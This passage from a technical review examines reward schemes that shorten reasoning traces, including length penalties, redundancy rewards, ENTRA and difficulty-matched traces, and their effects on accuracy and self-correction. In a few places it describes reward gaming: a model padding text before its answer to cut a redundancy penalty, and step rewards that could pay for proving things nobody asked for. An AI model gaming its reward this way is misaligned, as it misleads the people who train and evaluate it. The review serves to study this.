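| Nie and colleagues | 0.6–1.7B | HHEM-2.1 | Qwen3-32B, with right answers reported separately |
| Hu and colleagues | 4–8B | The model itself | Qwen3-235B, wrong answers only |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.5B | The model's hidden states | None |
| Pham and colleagues | 1.7–8B | Qwen3 model that learned from three judges | Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma 4 model |
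| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5B | Program with human solutions | Validity on 45 questions |

Nie and colleagues have the strongest design for measuring flawed traces with right answers, because they report those traces separately and use a judge unrelated to the training verifier. People did not grade the trained models' traces for any of the step results in the table.

All of these models are also small. In GRACE, the smallest model improved most with the step reward, perhaps because it had the most unfaithful steps to remove. The gains may therefore not carry over to the much larger models in everyday use. Larger models may also be better at writing sentences that score well without helping the argument.

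## Training experiments that penalise redundant steps

### A theorem about when to stop

An outcome reward is the same for a right answer after 50 tokens as after 5,000. Zhai and colleagues, who measured redundancy by cutting traces short, argue that this explains why reasoning models write so much. Their theorem states that if the reward ignores length, no policy that stops after a finite number of steps on average is optimal. (A policy is a rule for choosing what to do next.)

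In their model, a trace is a series of three kinds of action:

- **Advance**: try to make progress. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others.
- **Idle**: write something that makes no progress, such as a restatement or a check.
- **Stop**: give the answer.

The answer is right if at least K attempts have succeeded. Because no action can undo progress and there is no limit on length, another attempt can only help, so stopping always seems premature.

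The theorem is false as stated. In the model, a policy can base each action on everything that has happened so far, so it can count its successes and stop at the Kth. It will always be right, and it needs only K/p attempts on average, or six if K is 3 and p is 0.5. The proof wrongly treats the number of successes in M attempts as binomial, like the number of heads in M coin tosses, even when the successes determine M. For example, someone who tosses a coin until it lands heads always ends up with exactly one head.

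A weaker version holds if the model can't detect which attempts worked. With K = 1 and p = 0.5, five attempts give a 97% chance of success and ten give 99.9%, so another attempt always helps slightly. The chance would reach 100% only if the model never stopped, and then it would never answer. Real models fall between these two cases because they detect some of their failures and miss others.

Once the answer is certain to be right, an outcome reward gives a model no reason to stop promptly or to continue. This shows only that the reward permits overthinking, which is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that overthinking is "the unique optimal behaviour".

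### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

The assumption that no step undoes progress is also doubtful, because models sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and each extra round of checking corrects 20% of wrong answers but makes 5% of right ones wrong. Accuracy falls to 87.5% after one round and 85.6% after two, and approaches 80% with further rounds. In this example, the best policy is to skip the extra checking, even if tokens are free.

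Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's MATH-500 traces into tenths by length, and accuracy was lower in the longest traces. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% in the third and fourth tenths to 44% in the longest, and R1-Distill-7B's fell from a peak of 91% to 24%. The falls for QwQ and Qwen3 were much smaller.

Harder problems produce longer traces, so this doesn't show that length caused the errors. The token limit may also have contributed. The paper gives a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the longest tenth of traces averaged about 4,500 to 4,700 words for the two models with sharp falls, so many of those traces may have been cut off before the answer. Qwen3's longest tenth averaged 8,898 words, which wouldn't fit within 8,192 tokens, so the limit can't have applied to every model.

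*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared traces for the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. Across ten models, shorter traces were more often right, although the share of failed steps was a better predictor than length. The kind of extra text seems to matter too. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, examined 6,000 AIME traces from Qwen3-8B. Early, isolated repairs were common in right traces, while wrong traces more often had serious backtracking that continued and clustered near the end. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that wrong traces contained more recalculation and self-contradiction than right traces of similar length. These results are still only correlations, because a model may write more once its reasoning has gone wrong.

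A token limit prevents endless reasoning and encourages the model to finish, since an unfinished trace earns no reward. Models still don't always finish. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 140 of 697 wrong traces on a counting task kept verifying until the token budget ran out. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) goes further and gives an overlong response a reward of −1, lower than the reward for a wrong answer. But a limit only affects traces that come near it. Under a 16,000-token limit, a correct answer earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 5,000.

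### A price per token

The simplest remedy is to charge for every token:

reward = correctness − λ × length

Correctness is 1 or 0, and λ (lambda) is the price. Suppose a model can either write 1,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or write 3,000 and be right 90% of the time. The average rewards are:

| λ per 1,000 tokens | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
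| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The long trace gets a higher reward than the short one when the length penalty is below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and a lower reward when it is above. This threshold is the gain in accuracy (0.10) divided by the extra length (2,000 tokens).

Different questions have different break-even prices:

| Question | Short trace | Long trace | Break-even λ per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
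| Easy | 200 tokens, 97% right | 1,000 tokens, 99% right | 0.025 |
| Hard | 2,000 tokens, 10% right | 20,000 tokens, 50% right | 0.022 |

Shortening the easy trace requires λ above 0.025, but at those values the model also gives up on the hard question, so no single λ shortens the easy trace and keeps the hard one long. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) discusses this problem as a "difficulty-penalty mismatch". Someone who values every right answer equally and pays for every token might accept the result, since the hard answer really is expensive, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the hard questions solved.

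GRPO complicates the length penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If four answers are all wrong and have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any λ above zero. Training therefore teaches the model to stop sooner on questions that are too hard for it. *Think Dense, Not Long* avoids this by giving every wrong answer a reward of zero. When all the answers are right, their advantages still depend only on length.

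A large per-token penalty can sharply reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.2-1B with λ = 0.005 per token, which gives a correct 200-token answer zero reward. After 50 training steps, the average GSM8K response had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, so training worked as designed, but the penalty was too large. This result is weak evidence against smaller penalties.

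Even a moderate penalty can become harmful as training goes on. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between response length and correctness. Shorter responses were more often correct at first, but the correlation weakened as responses got shorter, and continued pressure to shorten them began to interfere with correctness.

*ExpThink* (2026) shows that results are sensitive to how harsh the reward is. With the harshest version, responses shrank from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 training steps, and accuracy on AMC competition problems fell from about 55% to below 35%. A milder version cut responses from about 7,300 tokens to 2,600 and raised accuracy to above 65%.

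Several variants try to penalise length less on hard questions. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), some methods adjust λ to the model's current accuracy, and others apply the penalty only after the model reaches a target accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses a bonus that shrinks with length. If the bonus is 100 divided by the number of tokens, adding 100 tokens lowers it by 0.5 for a 100-token response but by only 0.009 for a 1,000-token response.

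### Internal and external penalties

A price per token treats a needed calculation and a fifth check of the answer alike. Zhen and colleagues instead use their two measures, external redundancy (the share of the trace after the first correct answer) and internal redundancy (the similarity of neighbouring passages before it):

reward = correctness × internal factor × external factor

The external factor is 1 minus the external redundancy. The internal factor is 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−20(r − 0.7))), where r is the internal redundancy. It is 0.88 at r = 0.6, 0.5 at r = 0.7 and 0.12 at r = 0.8, so some similarity lowers it only slightly before it drops steeply. A right answer with 40% external redundancy and r = 0.6 earns 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.53, while a wrong answer earns zero at any length.

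They trained R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B with GRPO on this reward:

| Model | Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 1,555 | 513 | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 3,549 | 1,505 | 82.2% | 83.8% |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 8,681 | 6,077 | 28.5% | 34.0% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 844 | 318 | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 2,836 | 1,200 | 91.2% | 89.8% |
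| 7B | AIME 2024 | 7,241 | 5,025 | 52.3% | 53.2% |

Token counts fell by about 60% on the two easier tests and 30% on AIME, with little loss of accuracy. Some of the small model's improvement may come from extra practice on mathematics problems rather than from the penalties. The token counts exclude the closing statement of the answer, so they would not include any working that moved there.

The two penalties depend on each other. When Zhen and colleagues used only the external one, responses got shorter and then longer again. External redundancy is the proportion of a trace that comes after the answer, so a model can reduce it by padding the part before the answer. A trace with 400 tokens after the answer is 40% redundant if 600 tokens come before the answer, but only 25% redundant if 1,200 do. Adding the internal penalty stopped responses from getting longer again.

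Their two-stage experiment produced the finding, mentioned earlier, that text after the answer is safer to remove than text before it. They applied the external penalty to DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning, until only 9% of its text came after the answer, and then added the internal penalty. Nearly all the loss of accuracy came in the second stage, and the loss was largest on AIME. They suspect the model had started to leave out links between steps and make jumps it couldn't manage reliably.

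### ENTRA

Cai, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ENTRA*, target repeated words. Their method works as follows:

1. Score each token's importance as the log of the probability that the model gave it, plus a weight times the average attention that later tokens pay to it.
2. Set aside the most important 20%.
3. Calculate the entropy of the rest, a measure of how varied they are, and divide it by the log of the number of tokens left.

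Eight tokens score 1 if they are all different, and log 2 / log 8 = 1/3 if they consist of two distinct tokens that each appear four times. GRPO trains the model to raise this score.

| Model | Test | Tokens saved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 43% | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 34% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Weekly12K (Chinese) | 54% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
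| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 42% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 38% | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Weekly12K (Chinese) | 54% | 78.9% | 79.3% |

These are good savings for 200 training steps, but it is less clear that the method works for the reasons the paper gives. Long texts reuse common words even when they aren't redundant, so the score tends to fall with length and acts partly as a length penalty. The importance score also counts predictable tokens as important. Repeated text is easy to predict, so some of the repetition the method is meant to catch may end up in the protected 20%. The attention term was supposed to correct this kind of problem, but the paper gives its weight as 2 in one place and 0.0001 in another, and at 0.0001 it would have almost no effect.

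The reward formula as printed also has no term for correctness. If it is complete, a wrong answer in varied language gets as much reward as a right one, and accuracy may have stayed stable only because training was short and GRPO penalises drift from the original model.

A much simpler method worked almost as well. Cai and colleagues also sampled eight answers per question and trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the shortest to the longest, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse examples. On the three Chinese tests, this cut token use by an average of 66% and changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On MATH-500, it cut token use by only 22% and lowered accuracy by one point.

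### Traces matched to difficulty

Waheed, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More Tokens*, changed the training examples rather than the reward. GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of about 125,000 mathematics problems from 1 to 10, then condensed long traces by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, using the rating to guide how much detail to keep. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate the condensed traces, then used DPO to make the models more likely to produce these than the long originals. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

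| Test | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.9% (1,660) | 82.3% (1,527) | 88.0% (553) | 86.9% (498) |
| MATH | 77.0% (3,588) | 79.4% (3,269) | 86.0% (3,050) | 88.8% (2,745) |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% (6,768) | 23.4% (6,192) | 35.0% (6,360) | 31.7% (5,724) |
| HMMT | 12.2% (7,176) | 12.2% (6,458) | 24.4% (6,876) | 20.0% (6,188) |

The savings are only 8–10%. The paper's headline figure of up to 30% comes from models that answer questions about images. Although the method is supposed to adapt to difficulty, it saves no more on grade-school problems than on competition ones. For the 7B model, every token count after training is 90% of the count before, to the nearest token. Measured averages would be very unlikely to follow this pattern, so these counts may be estimates.

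Imitation without DPO shortened traces far more. On the easier GSM8K questions, the 7B model used 244 tokens instead of 553, and its accuracy rose slightly to 88.5%. On the harder AIME questions, it used 864 tokens instead of 6,360, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 8.4%. The training examples may partly explain this drop, since GPT-4o-mini removed about 90% of the text for most of the hard problems, compared with about 79% for the easiest.

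### Whether shorter traces are sounder

A shorter trace has fewer steps that could be false. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being false, about 39% of 50-step traces contain a false step, compared with 18% of 20-step traces. Shortening traces could therefore reduce the share that contain a false step, even if the remaining steps are no more reliable. It could also increase that share if it removed the steps used to catch mistakes.

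Waheed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate traces for 100 problems on correctness, completeness, clarity and redundancy. The models trained with both imitation and DPO scored higher than the originals on correctness and completeness, while imitation alone made traces clearer and less repetitive but lagged on correctness. But GPT-4o-mini had also condensed the training examples, so it may have given higher scores to its own style. A correctness rating can also rise simply because more answers are right.

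In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether shortening chain-of-thought reasoning makes models hallucinate more. They used questions that can't be answered from the supplied text and counted how often models responded that the question was unanswerable. L1 and Thinkless use reinforcement learning to control how much a model reasons, and O1-Pruner trains a model to prune its reasoning traces.

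| Model and method | Tokens before | Tokens after | Admitted it before | Admitted it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 | 1,125 | 395 | 51.0% | 34.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, Thinkless | 487 | 691 | 53.2% | 36.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B, L1 | 373 | 362 | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, L1 | 523 | 373 | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, O1-Pruner | 497 | 383 | 67.4% | 73.0% |

The two 1.5B models got much worse, the 7B model dropped by about 4 points, and the two larger models improved. Shorter text can't fully explain the declines, since the Thinkless model produced more text than the original on this test and still did worse. The scores are for final answers, so a model could answer correctly after several false steps.

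Training that penalises redundant steps does seem to weaken self-correction. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labels what each part of a trace does, such as exploring or verifying. Models trained for efficiency lost some of the more complex patterns of verification, and L1 models lost the most. The study also found that right answers were more common in traces with explicit checks near the beginning and the end. Losing some checks probably does little harm, though. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes an AIME problem on which the original model checked its answer seven times after first reaching it. One trained version checked three times and another not at all, and both were right.

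The evidence on readability is also mixed. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had to find errors in traces complained that long ones were repetitive and hard to keep in mind, but also that some steps jumped too abruptly. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether weaker models could finish a problem when given part of a trace. Of the 12 models that produced traces, GPT-OSS-120B was the least repetitive but ranked 11th for how much its traces helped. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the second most repetitive and ranked first for helpfulness. This compares different models rather than the same model before and after its traces were shortened, but it suggests that a concise trace can leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

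### Paying for checks without paying for padding

A length penalty can remove a useful check. In the earlier example, the model gets one multiplication in twenty wrong but has reliable checks. If each check takes 30 tokens and λ = 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a check adds a penalty of 0.0015 and raises accuracy by 0.05, so the reward clearly favours it.

GRPO could still train the check away. Suppose a group has eight traces, four with the check and four without, that are otherwise the same length. In 81% of such groups, none of the unchecked traces contains a mistake. All eight answers are then right, so the traces differ only in the check, and those with it get an advantage of −1 however small λ is. In the other 19%, the checked traces get about +0.4. Their average advantage is about −0.74, so checking becomes less common. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the average would be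 slightly positive. Real traces vary in length for many other reasons, which makes the penalty on any one check much smaller, but the example shows how GRPO can remove a useful check that rarely changes the answer.

Step rewards have the opposite weakness, because they can reinforce true sentences that don't help, as in the film example. Zhai and colleagues suggest rewarding each verified advance to reduce idle text. But unless the rewards stop once the problem is solved, a model could collect more by proving things nobody asked for.

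A scorer trained to find errors can't easily fix redundancy. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) describes a method for removing steps from finished traces. When process reward models replaced its scorer, the method removed much less, because those models tended to keep wordy but valid steps.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tries to combine the two aims. Its method rewards each step for progress, measured as a gain in log-probability much like Ton and colleagues' information gain. It penalises length only in traces longer than the median correct one in their group, and gives steps with smaller gains a larger share of the penalty. With the gains from the earlier pens example (1.39 for the multiplication, 0 for the check and 0.20 for the addition) and a temperature of 1, the check would receive 48% of the penalty and the multiplication 12%. Training therefore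 still discourages a check that finds no error more than any other step in an overlong trace. The median threshold gives the check some protection, but only if most of the correct traces in the group include a similar one.
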